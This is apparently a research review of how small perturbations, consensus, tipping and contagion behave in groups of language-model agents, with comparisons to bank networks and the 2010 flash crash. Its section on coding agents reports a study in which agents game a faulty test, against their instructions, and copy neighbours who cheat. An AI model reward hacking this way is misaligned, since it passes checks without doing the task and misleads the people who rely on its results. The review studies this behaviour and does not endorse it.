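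The loop either repeated a text such as "is it is it" or wandered chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a fixed push to the model's internal state. Jones found positive exponents in models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. In the smallest model, he ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations. The two runs separated for 190 of the chaotic loops and stayed together for 182 of the repeating ones, so rounding errors mattered mainly where the dynamics amplified them. Jones also proved that a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle are both stable at one setting, so the model's long-run text can depend on where it starts.

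He compared starting gaps of several sizes to tell a real exponent from rounding noise. A real exponent is the same at every size, but with noise the estimate rises as the starting gap shrinks, because the noise quickly pushes the copies apart until the gap is as large as the noise.

This is good evidence that a language model can be part of a chaotic system, but it mostly concerns one model reading its own output. When Jones linked two copies, the difference between them grew at roughly the rate expected from the single loop's exponent. He notes that ordinary text generation, with sampled tokens and a growing context, is a different system.

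### Committees of five

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) reports the most direct test on a group. Five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and chose among three options. The test used 12 questions, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent read the question, a table of the group's current state and up to 15 earlier arguments, then wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option. The researchers averaged these preferences over the five agents, measured the average distance between runs, and fitted a line to the logarithm of that distance over rounds 3 to 20.

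In one set of experiments, five agents all used the small model Qwen2.5-7B and ran on a single machine, set up so that repeating a run with the same input gave the same result. The researchers gave the agents 20 versions of each question: the original, ten rewordings and nine changes of formatting, all with the same facts and options. On nearly every question, the runs diverged over the rounds of discussion, and the final recommendation often changed. When the agents answered once, without discussion, their decisions usually depended less on the wording, though not for every question. Discussion therefore tended to amplify differences that the wording had already produced.

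The other set used commercial models at temperature zero and compared about 20 repeated runs of exactly the same question for each type of committee. Uniform committees used only GPT-4.1-mini, while mixed ones combined GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini. In some committees the agents had roles: a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. The table gives the results for one health question, with the growth each slope implies over the 17 rounds.

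| Committee | Slope per round | Growth of the gap, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Roles raised the slope in uniform committees and lowered it in mixed ones, so more variety did not always mean more divergence. On this question, removing the chair's role, which was to draw the discussion together, lowered the slope more than removing any other role. It also lowered the slope on all four other questions tested, most clearly on health and immigration. Shortening the agents' memory from 15 arguments to 3 lowered the slope on all four questions tested, and shortening it to 1 lowered it on both questions on which that was tried. Forgetting also steadied learning in random games, but in the committees a shorter memory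 also means that each agent reads less of what the others wrote.

Shimao and colleagues say their slopes are practical indices of instability and don't prove deterministic chaos. The commercial results are weaker than that, because a positive slope doesn't require any amplification. If each run picks up a small independent random change every round, the gap between runs grows as the square root of time, and the same fit over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of about 0.051. If runs drift apart at a constant speed, the slope is about 0.102. All four measured slopes are below 0.102, and two are almost equal to 0.051. Only the shape of the curves could show whether the growth was exponential, and 17 rounds is a short span for judging that.

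Noise can't explain the divergence on the deterministic machine, but the agents reread the altered question in every round, so the committees had different inputs throughout the discussion, not only at the start. Two versions of a question may lead to two different stable conclusions, in which case the gap between the committees grows while each one settles. Changing a description can alter how a group behaves even when both versions are accurate. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), populations of GPT agents aligned when they read a summary of the group's state but not when they read it as histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when they were more strongly coupled.

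Regardless of this, someone who reads one transcript from such a committee can't tell whether a trivial change in wording would have led to a different recommendation.

### Error cascades in long-running agents

Small differences might also build up unnoticed and then cause a sudden collapse. In a sandpile, grains added one at a time eventually produce avalanches of every size. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because the system moves by itself to a critical point, where avalanche sizes follow a power law, with no typical size. In *World Model Science*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, Song and Cai (2027) looked for this in single agents on long tasks, including puzzles, customer service and household simulations. At every step, they compared the situation implied by the agent's actions with the true one, and they counted each unbroken stretch of large errors as an avalanche.

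When the researchers deliberately put an agent under stress in a puzzle, the level of stress predicted collapse with a score of 0.979, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stress that arose naturally in customer-service tasks predicted later failure with a score of only 0.616, about as well as task difficulty did. Errors came in clusters, or avalanches, which could grow larger in longer tasks. But in the customer-service tasks, a pure power law fitted the avalanche sizes less well than distributions that cap the largest avalanches or make them rarer. A simple model in which an error tends to persist from one step to the next explained part of the clustering.

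Several other signs of criticality were also missing. In the household tasks, agents quickly abandoned false beliefs instead of getting trapped in them, though they often abandoned correct ones too. Different prompts did not produce clearly separate kinds of behaviour. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

They describe the spread of errors as "weak chaos", a term that is easy to misread. When steps depended on a chain of earlier results, differences usually grew more like a power of time than exponentially, and they stayed bounded. Power-law growth corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of zero. The results are not direct evidence about groups, because each agent worked alone.

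### Messages before play

Two studies from one research group at Northeastern University found that communication makes agents steadier. Both used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) in ten-round games between two agents. In some games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every move, which was not binding and didn't affect the payoffs.

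In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, presented in six ways, such as a business or team matter. They measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round deviated from a smooth curve. Messages reduced these deviations significantly in 17 of 24 combinations of model and presentation. For Qwen in the business version, the typical deviation fell from 0.41 to 0.005.

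At temperature zero, Qwen without messages fluctuated strongly in five of the six versions and Granite in all six, so random sampling can't be the only source of the fluctuations. Messages removed all or most of these fluctuations, but can occasionally create them. Falcon was perfectly steady without messages, but with them its deviation rose from 0 to 0.43 in the "social" version.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) extended the work to four games and 19,200 pairs of agents. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. The reduction was significant in 71 of 96 combinations, but in five the rate rose. Messages reduced the rate by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

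Most of what the messages suppressed was a two-step cycle, not chaos or noise. An agent that chose at random each round, with fixed probabilities, would switch at most half the time, but 91.5 per cent of Qwen agents without messages switched at every opportunity. This cycle probably has little to do with the overshooting seen in congestion games, because Qwen agents also switched almost every time in a game where one action is better whatever the partner does. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer, though they didn't test this. When they replayed Qwen's decisions with different messages, even an unrelated text had more than half the immediate steadying effect of the partner's real message.

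Discussion seems to make committees less stable and messages seem to make games more stable, but the studies measured different things. Shimao and colleagues compared separate runs, whereas Lorè and colleagues looked at changes within each run. A committee whose runs each moved steadily to a different conclusion would count as unstable by the first measure and stable by the second. A pair of players that alternates between choices forever has the highest possible rate of switching, but two runs of it may never diverge.

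### What small groups say about large ones

None of these studies measured how the growth of a small difference depends on the number of agents. The committees always had five members, so the single-answer comparison shows that interaction can add to the divergence, but not whether a committee of ten would diverge faster than a committee of five.

Kong and colleagues ran conversations with 1, 3, 5 and 10 agents and found no reliable increase in how widely the conversations ranged as the number of agents grew. A single model talking to itself slowed down in the same way. However, the groups of ten ran for only 30 rounds, with two runs per model, and the range of topics does not measure how fast small differences grow.

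Lore and Heydari also placed 50 agents on networks, with ten simulations for each model and network. Full messages helped much less than they did in pairs, with no improvement larger than about 0.02. One-word messages made Qwen and Gemma significantly less steady on a random network. The format also changed, with each agent sending one message to all its neighbours and choosing its actions towards all of them in a single reply, so these results can't be attributed to group size.

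Larger committees alone wouldn't answer the question either. The theoretical predictions depend on each agent's total exposure to the others. In a committee of 50, an agent with a memory of 15 arguments would read only a small part of each round, so its total exposure might hardly grow.

### Separating chaos, noise and multiple outcomes

A better experiment would run two copies of a committee and change the state of one copy once. In one round, the experimenter could edit that copy's table of stated preferences, raising one agent's support for an option from 0.40 to 0.41, and leave the question and all later inputs untouched. Both copies should run on the same machine in the same way. If the agents sample their words, both copies should also use the same sequence of random numbers, so that chance affects them equally.

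| Test | Noise in a stable group | Chaos | Several stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change, same random numbers | The gap fades | The gap grows to the full range of behaviour | The gap fades, except near a boundary between outcomes |
| A change ten times smaller | The gap fades | The copies still separate, but later | Fewer starting points lead to different outcomes |
| A new change late in the run | The gap fades | The gap grows again | The gap fades |
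| Many long runs | All vary around one state | All keep moving through the same range | Runs end in a few distinct groups |

A small change made late in a run is the most useful test for telling chaos from several stable outcomes, since either can make two copies that differ slightly early on end up far apart. Counting the stable outcomes takes many runs. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) followed eight parallel "worlds" for each population and level of social influence, which is enough to show that histories differ but few for counting distinct outcomes.

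The runs would also have to be much longer than 20 rounds. If the gap grows at 0.0947 per round, the steepest slope in the committee table, making the initial change ten times smaller delays the separation by 24 rounds. A few hundred rounds would leave time to test changes of several sizes and a change made late in the run. Repeating the experiment with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, once with every agent reading all the others and once with each reading a fixed number of neighbours, would give the first direct measurement of how the growth rate depends on group size.

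## How group size changes agreement, tipping and the spread of behaviour

The committee experiments kept group size fixed. Other researchers have varied it, in simulations with up to 100,000 agents, but they measured whether the agents agree, what they agree on and how far one agent's behaviour spreads. They found sudden changes, but most of these come from multistability or contagion (where each agent that changes its behaviour leads others to change theirs), neither of which requires chaos.

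### Agreement on a meaningless choice

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked groups of language-model agents to choose between two arbitrarily named options, such as "k" and "z". Each group starts evenly split. One randomly chosen agent at a time then reads a list of all the others' choices and states its own. The agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the study covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families.

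Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

½·[1 + tanh(F·m)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number F is the "majority force". If the others are split 60 to 40, an agent with F = 0 picks the majority's option half the time, one with F = 1 picks it 60 per cent of the time, and one with F = 2 picks it 69 per cent of the time.

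Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet in which every atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. In a large group, it gives

dm/dt = −m + tanh(F·m).

Near an even split, tanh(F·m) is close to F·m, so a small majority grows at the rate F − 1. This is the case of agents that all follow the average, with a damping of 1. The even split is stable if F is below 1, and the group fluctuates around it. If F is above 1, it is unstable, and the group moves to one of two stable majorities. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "stable" if it agrees, but in the terms used here, it agrees because the even split is unstable.

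Unanimity requires a stronger force, F. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2F), so a group of n agents has about n·e^(−2F) dissenters at any time. This number is below 1 only if F exceeds ½·ln n, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time needed to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of n above that threshold but exponentially below it, so in practice a large group below the threshold never becomes unanimous.

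Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the measured force fell as the list of opinions grew longer. It dropped below the threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so these group sizes are weak evidence about current models.

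These critical sizes are the limits for unanimity, and a group above them can still have a large majority. At GPT-4o's limit of 80 agents, F is about 2.2, and by the formula nearly 99 per cent of the group would still be on the same side. With 1,000 agents and F = 2, about 979 would agree. The majority disappears only when F falls below 1.

It is not clear why the force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception. In its tests, agents recognised a majority of 75 to 25 in a list of any length, but were worse at recognising slight majorities in long lists. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in how well models counted items in shorter and longer lists, and link the decline to the social framing of the prompt. Whatever the cause, interaction strength fell as the group grew, whereas May's limit assumes it stays constant. The study varied n and measured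 interaction strength, but every group used a single model, so it did not test diversity.

### Larger groups with more predictable outcomes

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that larger groups usually reached agreement as reliably as small ones, and that what they would agree on became easier to predict. The agents played a "naming game" in which two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings.

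Running a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in large populations, so the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every one of the 1,365 possible histories. They then simulated agents with those probabilities.

Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. In a very large population,

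dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j).

The first term subtracts agents whose memory changes from k when they meet another agent, and the second adds agents whose memory becomes k. Each of the two words has a fixed point where every agent remembers only that word. Flint and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian at both points. For most combinations of model and word pair, either one point was stable and the other unstable, or both were stable.

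The equation doesn't contain n, so adding agents changes neither the fixed points nor their stability, but it does reduce the effect of chance. If agents pick either word with equal probability, the share picking one of them typically differs from one half by 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. Chance can therefore lead a small group to either outcome, while a large group that starts with empty memories follows the equation to the same outcome every time. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favoured word won 60 per cent of the time with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and practically always with 1,000. For other combinations of model and word pair, the group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000.

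Even a predictable outcome may not be the one that individual agents favoured. For one pair of words, Llama agents on their own preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

The only cases in which growth prevented agreement were also in Llama populations. With the words "less" and "more", both consensus points are unstable, so a large population keeps using a mixture of both words. With "old" and "young", one point is unstable and the other is on the boundary. Flint and colleagues say the resulting mixtures change over time but leave a systematic analysis for later, so it is not known whether these populations cycle or do something more complicated.

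This study varied the group size n while keeping the model and each agent's exposure to others the same. That probably explains much of the contrast with the work of De Marzo and colleagues, whose agents had to read a longer list as the group grew.

### Critical mass

When a population has two stable conventions, a committed minority can sometimes move it from one to the other. Committed agents always choose the same option, whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the population abandon its current convention.

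The magnet formula shows why there is a threshold. Suppose F = 2 and nearly all agents support the first option. If 15 per cent of the population is committed to the second, about 88 per cent of the remaining agents still support the first. At about 16 per cent, the fixed point with a majority for the first option disappears, and the whole population moves to the second. With F = 3, the committed share must reach about 24 per cent before this happens. A stronger tendency to follow the majority therefore makes the population harder to tip. However, a monitor that tracks only the level of support would show little change until just before the jump.

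*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier estimates of the critical mass. These were 25 per cent in experiments with people and between 10 and 40 per cent in theoretical models. In populations of AI agents, the critical mass ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the language model.

This range is wide partly because the critical mass depends on which two conventions are competing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found this in simulations based on four open models, reported in *Indirect tipping*. A small minority may be able to move a population from one convention to another even when the reverse change needs a majority. A convention can also resist one alternative but be easily replaced by another. Committed agents can therefore sometimes move a population, through an intermediate convention, to one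 they could not have established directly. This is uncommon, as fewer than a tenth of the routes with one intermediate step required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change. Still, testing a convention against a single alternative isn't enough to show that it is secure.

The researchers varied the number of agents, the share of committed agents and the number of available options. In smaller populations, the critical mass of committed agents needed to overturn a convention could rise or fall as agents joined, but it levelled off in large ones. Each population ran on a single model. The critical mass differed between models, so replacing some of the agents with a new model could make a secure convention vulnerable.

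### Who meets whom

In the two studies based on the naming game, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues placed agents with the same measured probabilities on networks. They varied both the number of agents, from 1,000 to 100,000, and the pattern of links, but did not mix models.

For three of the four models, agreement took longer when agents had fewer neighbours. Populations based on a Qwen model needed up to 12 times as long as fully connected ones when each agent had four neighbours, and at most 1.8 times as long when each had 16. The network rarely affected which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. This count excludes the two pairs on which large Llama populations fail to agree.

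In one case, however, whether the agents agreed at all depended on the network. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "old" or "young" when everyone could meet everyone, but they always agreed when each agent had the same four neighbours throughout. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, the agents again failed to agree. The agents therefore had to keep meeting the same partners, not just have few of them.

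The critical mass also depended heavily on the committed agents' positions in the network. In networks of 10,000 agents with a few heavily connected hubs, Passaro and colleagues found a median critical mass of 16 per cent when committed agents were in random positions, 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links.

The effect of having fewer links depended on the model. When committed agents were placed at random, the median share of committed agents needed to displace the favoured word in populations of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 29 per cent when every agent could meet every other to 13 per cent when each had four neighbours. In Llama populations, it rose from 24 to 31 per cent.

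### Contagion

How far a behaviour spreads depends on R, the average number of other agents that one deviating agent converts. If R = 0.5, one deviation leads to half a conversion on average, those converts lead to another quarter, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − R), which is 2 here and 10 when R = 0.9. If R is above 1, each step produces more converts than the last, until few agents remain to convert.

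R has the same role as the spectral radius in a discrete-time system. If k other agents read each agent's work, and each reader copies it with probability q, then R is roughly k·q. As with May's limit, adding agents matters only if each agent gains readers or the readers become more likely to copy.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested how well a single agent's behaviour predicts such a cascade. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents running on the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a short political post and the number of its contacts that had shared it, then decided whether to share it. An agent that declined got another chance each time more of its contacts shared the post.

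The researchers also queried single agents 200 times for every combination of post, number of contacts and number of those contacts sharing it. They predicted the cascades in the full simulations quite accurately from these answers alone, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network.

The predictions failed when they left out the number of contacts. Agents shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when they saw 2 of their 10 contacts share it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when they saw 20 of their 100 contacts share it. A single measured value of interaction strength would not have captured this difference.

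In the sparsest network, agents had two contacts on average, and an agent reached by a cascade could pass it on to about two more. A very small cascade can therefore grow only if agents share a post about half the time or more after one contact has shared it. One of the four posts came close to meeting this condition. Agents with three contacts shared it 82 per cent of the time after one contact had, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other posts. It was the only post whose spread jumped suddenly on this network, reaching about 73 per cent of the agents from an initial 1.6 per cent.

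Baumann and Starnini varied the network and the post but kept n and the model the same. They also showed that the factor 1/(1 − R) magnifies small errors in the measured responses, so predictions are least reliable near the point where a cascade takes off.

### Cheating among coding agents

Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether reward hacking spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the faulty test.

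The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In each round, an agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the other agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent.

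The planted cheater can't have caused all of this cheating. About 21 of the 191 unplanted agents (11 per cent) cheated, but only six agents had seen the planted cheater's code by then. Seeing honest agents fail may have prompted some of the other cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when they saw no earlier work.

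The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may also overstate the influence of neighbours, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random. Some agents may have had more of them because cheating was common throughout their network. The small-team experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Seeing one cheat marked as accepted raised the share of cheaters from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat, so R would have been close to zero among its copies.

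R also depended on the task and on what else the agents could read. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions cheated, although the networks were just as large. On the first problem, cheating reached 12 per cent instead of 30 per cent after three rounds when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

Vaid varied how the links between agents were arranged, while keeping the number of agents and the number of links per agent the same. Cheating reached 26 per cent in networks where an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of one another and 34 per cent in networks with random links, but the experiment was too small to show whether the arrangement mattered. A separate comparison varied the number of agents and found that, when agents saw no earlier work, cheating was almost absent both in teams of 7 (0 of 155 agents) and in teams of 256 (2 of 159). None of these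 networks combined different models.

### Teams with a shared task

Researchers have mostly measured performance in task groups. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight agents discuss exam questions for three rounds. The agents spoke in turn, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent gave the final answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise as the first few agents were added and then fall as the group grew further, a pattern the researchers call an inverted U. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding agents only made the results worse.

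The evidence for the inverted U is weak. In one test, a Qwen model's accuracy in abstract algebra was 61 per cent with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the group of four gave only six more correct answers than the group of two, and four more than the group of eight. The early rise is also partly a matter of definition, because the claim covers only systems in which at least two group sizes do as well as a single agent.

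Li and colleagues also found that answers usually varied more between runs as agents joined, but that the variation could shrink again in the largest groups. They call this "pseudo-stability" because these groups were failing consistently. Someone who monitored only the variation would mistake it for an improvement.

In the study, agents in larger groups also had more to read. When the researchers padded all the discussions to the same length with neutral text, the rise and fall remained, so longer text alone probably doesn't explain it. They also varied diversity in a limited sense, by removing the agents' assigned personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise, which changed the accuracy but not the overall pattern. All agents in a group used the same model.

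Anthropic had larger teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared body of code. Agents submitted their changes as "pull requests", which the team could merge into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of requests that the agents merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of requests that were merged fell steeply as the team grew. At 80 agents, these teams opened 876 and 980 requests but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests even in large teams, but they did so by hardly working together, with the typical agent writing nearly all the code in its own files.

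In May's terms, agents running on these two newer models kept connectance low. An agent that doesn't touch the others' files can neither disrupt nor improve their work, however many agents there are. Only Sonnet 5 had both a lot of shared code and a high merged share. Anthropic varied n, the model and the instructions, but not the mixture of models within a team, and it measured code sharing without controlling it. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

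## What automated markets show

Trading programs reacted to one another within fractions of a second long before anyone put language models into groups. Finance also has theory that builds directly on May's work, although most of it concerns banks that lend to one another, not algorithms.

### From food webs to banks

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, May returned to his stability criterion with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011), they argued that complexity can destabilise a financial system as it does a model ecosystem. In their simplified model, each bank lends to other banks, holds other assets and has capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, and its creditors then lose what they lent it.

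In this model, more links can make the system safer. Suppose all banks are the same size, with capital equal to 4 per cent of their assets, and one fails while owing other banks 20 per cent of its assets. If it has two creditors and repays neither, each loses 10 per cent of its assets and fails too. If it has ten, each loses 2 per cent and survives. But if capital is only 1 per cent of assets, the creditors fail in both cases, so having ten creditors leads to ten further failures rather than two.

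Haldane and May thought two other kinds of contagion mattered more in practice, and additional links do not dilute either. In the first, failing banks sell assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of the same assets at every other bank. In the second, frightened banks call in their loans, which leads the borrowers to call in theirs.

They also showed why a system of similar banks can be fragile even if each bank is safer. Suppose there are five banks and five unrelated kinds of asset, each with a 1 per cent chance of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion. If every bank holds an equal share of all five assets, their formula puts that chance at 26 in ten billion. Identical banks can only fail together, so each bank's own risk of failure is also 26 in ten billion, down from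 1 per cent. Spreading the assets is therefore worse only if a collapse of the whole system does far more damage than the separate failures that spreading prevents.

The physicist Neil Johnson objected that such toy models need rigorous statistical validation before anyone bases policy on them. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* quotes him asking whether one would fly in a paper plane scaled up to a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable and considered knowledge of network structure essential for studying banking risk.

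### Loops that return a loss

Real networks of loans are not random, and Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2016), in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, worked out what makes a particular one unstable. When a borrower weakens, its lender has to value the loan at less than before, so the lender loses equity (another word for capital) even if nobody defaults. Let h_i be the share of its original equity that bank i has lost. Then

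h_i(t + 1) = h_i(1) + Σ_j Λ_ij·p(h_j(t)),

where h_i(1) is the loss from an initial outside shock, Λ_ij is bank i's loan to bank j divided by bank i's equity, and p is the probability that a borrower will default, given its losses so far. For simplicity, a lender recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults.

If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Λ is below 1, a small shock dies out, whatever the form of p. If it is above 1, the network amplifies shocks for at least some forms of p, including the simplest, p(h) = h, in which a bank that has lost 10 per cent of its equity has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting.

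Amplification requires loops. If A lends to B and B lends to C, but C lends to nobody, a loss at C reaches B and then A, and stops there, so the largest eigenvalue is zero. If C also lends to A, the loss comes back to C. If each of the three loans equals 80 per cent of the lender's equity and p(h) = h, then when C loses 10 per cent of its equity, B loses 8 per cent and A loses 6.4 per cent, and the loss returns to C as 5.1 per cent. The loss fades because it roughly halves each time it goes around the loop.

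Now let C belong to two such loops, with two different pairs of banks. Its loss travels round both and returns twice, as 10.2 per cent in total, so it grows with every lap. No loan exceeds the lender's equity, and the five banks' loans average only 96 per cent of their equity. A regulator who checked each loan separately, or only the average, would see nothing wrong. (C itself is more exposed than the others, with loans worth 160 per cent of its equity.)

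Adding links can create such loops even if no bank takes on more risk in total. Bardoscia and colleagues used the 2013 balance sheets of the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union. The loans between these banks are confidential, so they began with random networks without loops that matched each bank's total lending and borrowing. They then added loans one at a time, spreading the same totals over more partners. In 100 repetitions, the network could become unstable with as few as 3 per cent of the possible loans in place (about 70 of 2,450). The eigenvalue rose when a new loan closed a loop. Otherwise it fell, because the loans in existing loops became smaller. Some networks switched between stable and unstable several times, but all were unstable once every bank lent to every other.

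The effect of adding banks depends on the average ratio of a bank's loans to its equity, which the largest eigenvalue approaches in a large random network. A small network with an average above 1 can happen to be stable if it has few strong loops, but it becomes unstable as it grows if the average and the number of loans per bank stay constant. A large random network with an average below 1 remains stable however many banks join. The average plays the role of nCμ in May's model, so stability depends on the banks' total exposure rather than their number.

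These results describe vulnerability, not actual crises. Many real lenders recover some of their money after a default, which lowers the eigenvalue. The assumption that p(h) = h is also pessimistic. If p(h) were h², a bank that had lost 10 per cent of its equity would have only a 1 per cent chance of defaulting, and a small enough shock would fade in any network.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

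In the best-documented failure of a market full of algorithms, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' shares, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes one afternoon and then recovered. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes the regulators' early findings, which concentrated on the hour from 2 p.m. and on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. About 250 firms traded the E-mini in that hour, and one of them did nothing but sell between 2:32 and 2:51.

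That firm's selling program aimed for 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and resold them within moments, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Other participants withdrew, and the price collapsed. Shortly after 2:45 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then began to recover, although the firm was still selling. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, the regulators' final report also shows how the loss of liquidity (the supply of willing buyers and sellers) led some individual shares and funds to trade at absurd prices.

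Under such a rule, a program's own sales can make it sell more. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Selling 1,000 more contracts then adds 1,000 × k to the volume, and the program, at 9% of volume, sells 90 × k more in the next minute. If k is above about 11, sales grow from minute to minute. Whether this happens depends on how often traders resell contracts, which need not rise with the number of traders.

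Two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the final version of their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) on 30 September. Misunderstood Finance's blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints its lessons. One is that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices. Another is that selling programs and other trading algorithms can together quickly use up a market's liquidity, even when trading volume is high.

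Research on the high-frequency traders reached a similar conclusion. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) found from records of individual transactions that these traders did not trigger the crash, but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The later published version, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared 6 May with the three previous days and found that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The two findings are compatible because a program that resells whatever it buys within moments does little harm when other buyers are waiting, but passes on the selling pressure when they are not.

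The evidence therefore supports amplification rather than a single cause. The high-frequency traders had behaved the same way on days without a crash, so their behaviour was not enough to produce one. The large sale alone doesn't explain the event either, because prices rose during its last few minutes. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because that would require rerunning the afternoon without one of them.

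The crash also provides little evidence about the effect of the number of algorithms. In an early draft, Kirilenko and colleagues (2010) sorted more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day into six categories. Their comparison with earlier days shows how the same kinds of trader behaved under different selling pressure, but not what would have happened with fewer traders. A crash isn't evidence of chaos either, because a stable system can also move far from its fixed point before returning, as in the earlier example of a follower and a contrarian with unequal strengths. The market did return within minutes, but we can't tell whether it would have done so without the pause.

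### Simulated runs by language-model agents

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents, one using simulations and the other using mathematics. Neither uses data from agents trading in real markets.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven models from six families in three situations. Every agent in a run used the same model. In the bank run, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. In the debt rollover, eight lenders whose loans fall due at different times decide whether to demand repayment or wait. In the crowdfunding game, a project needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers.

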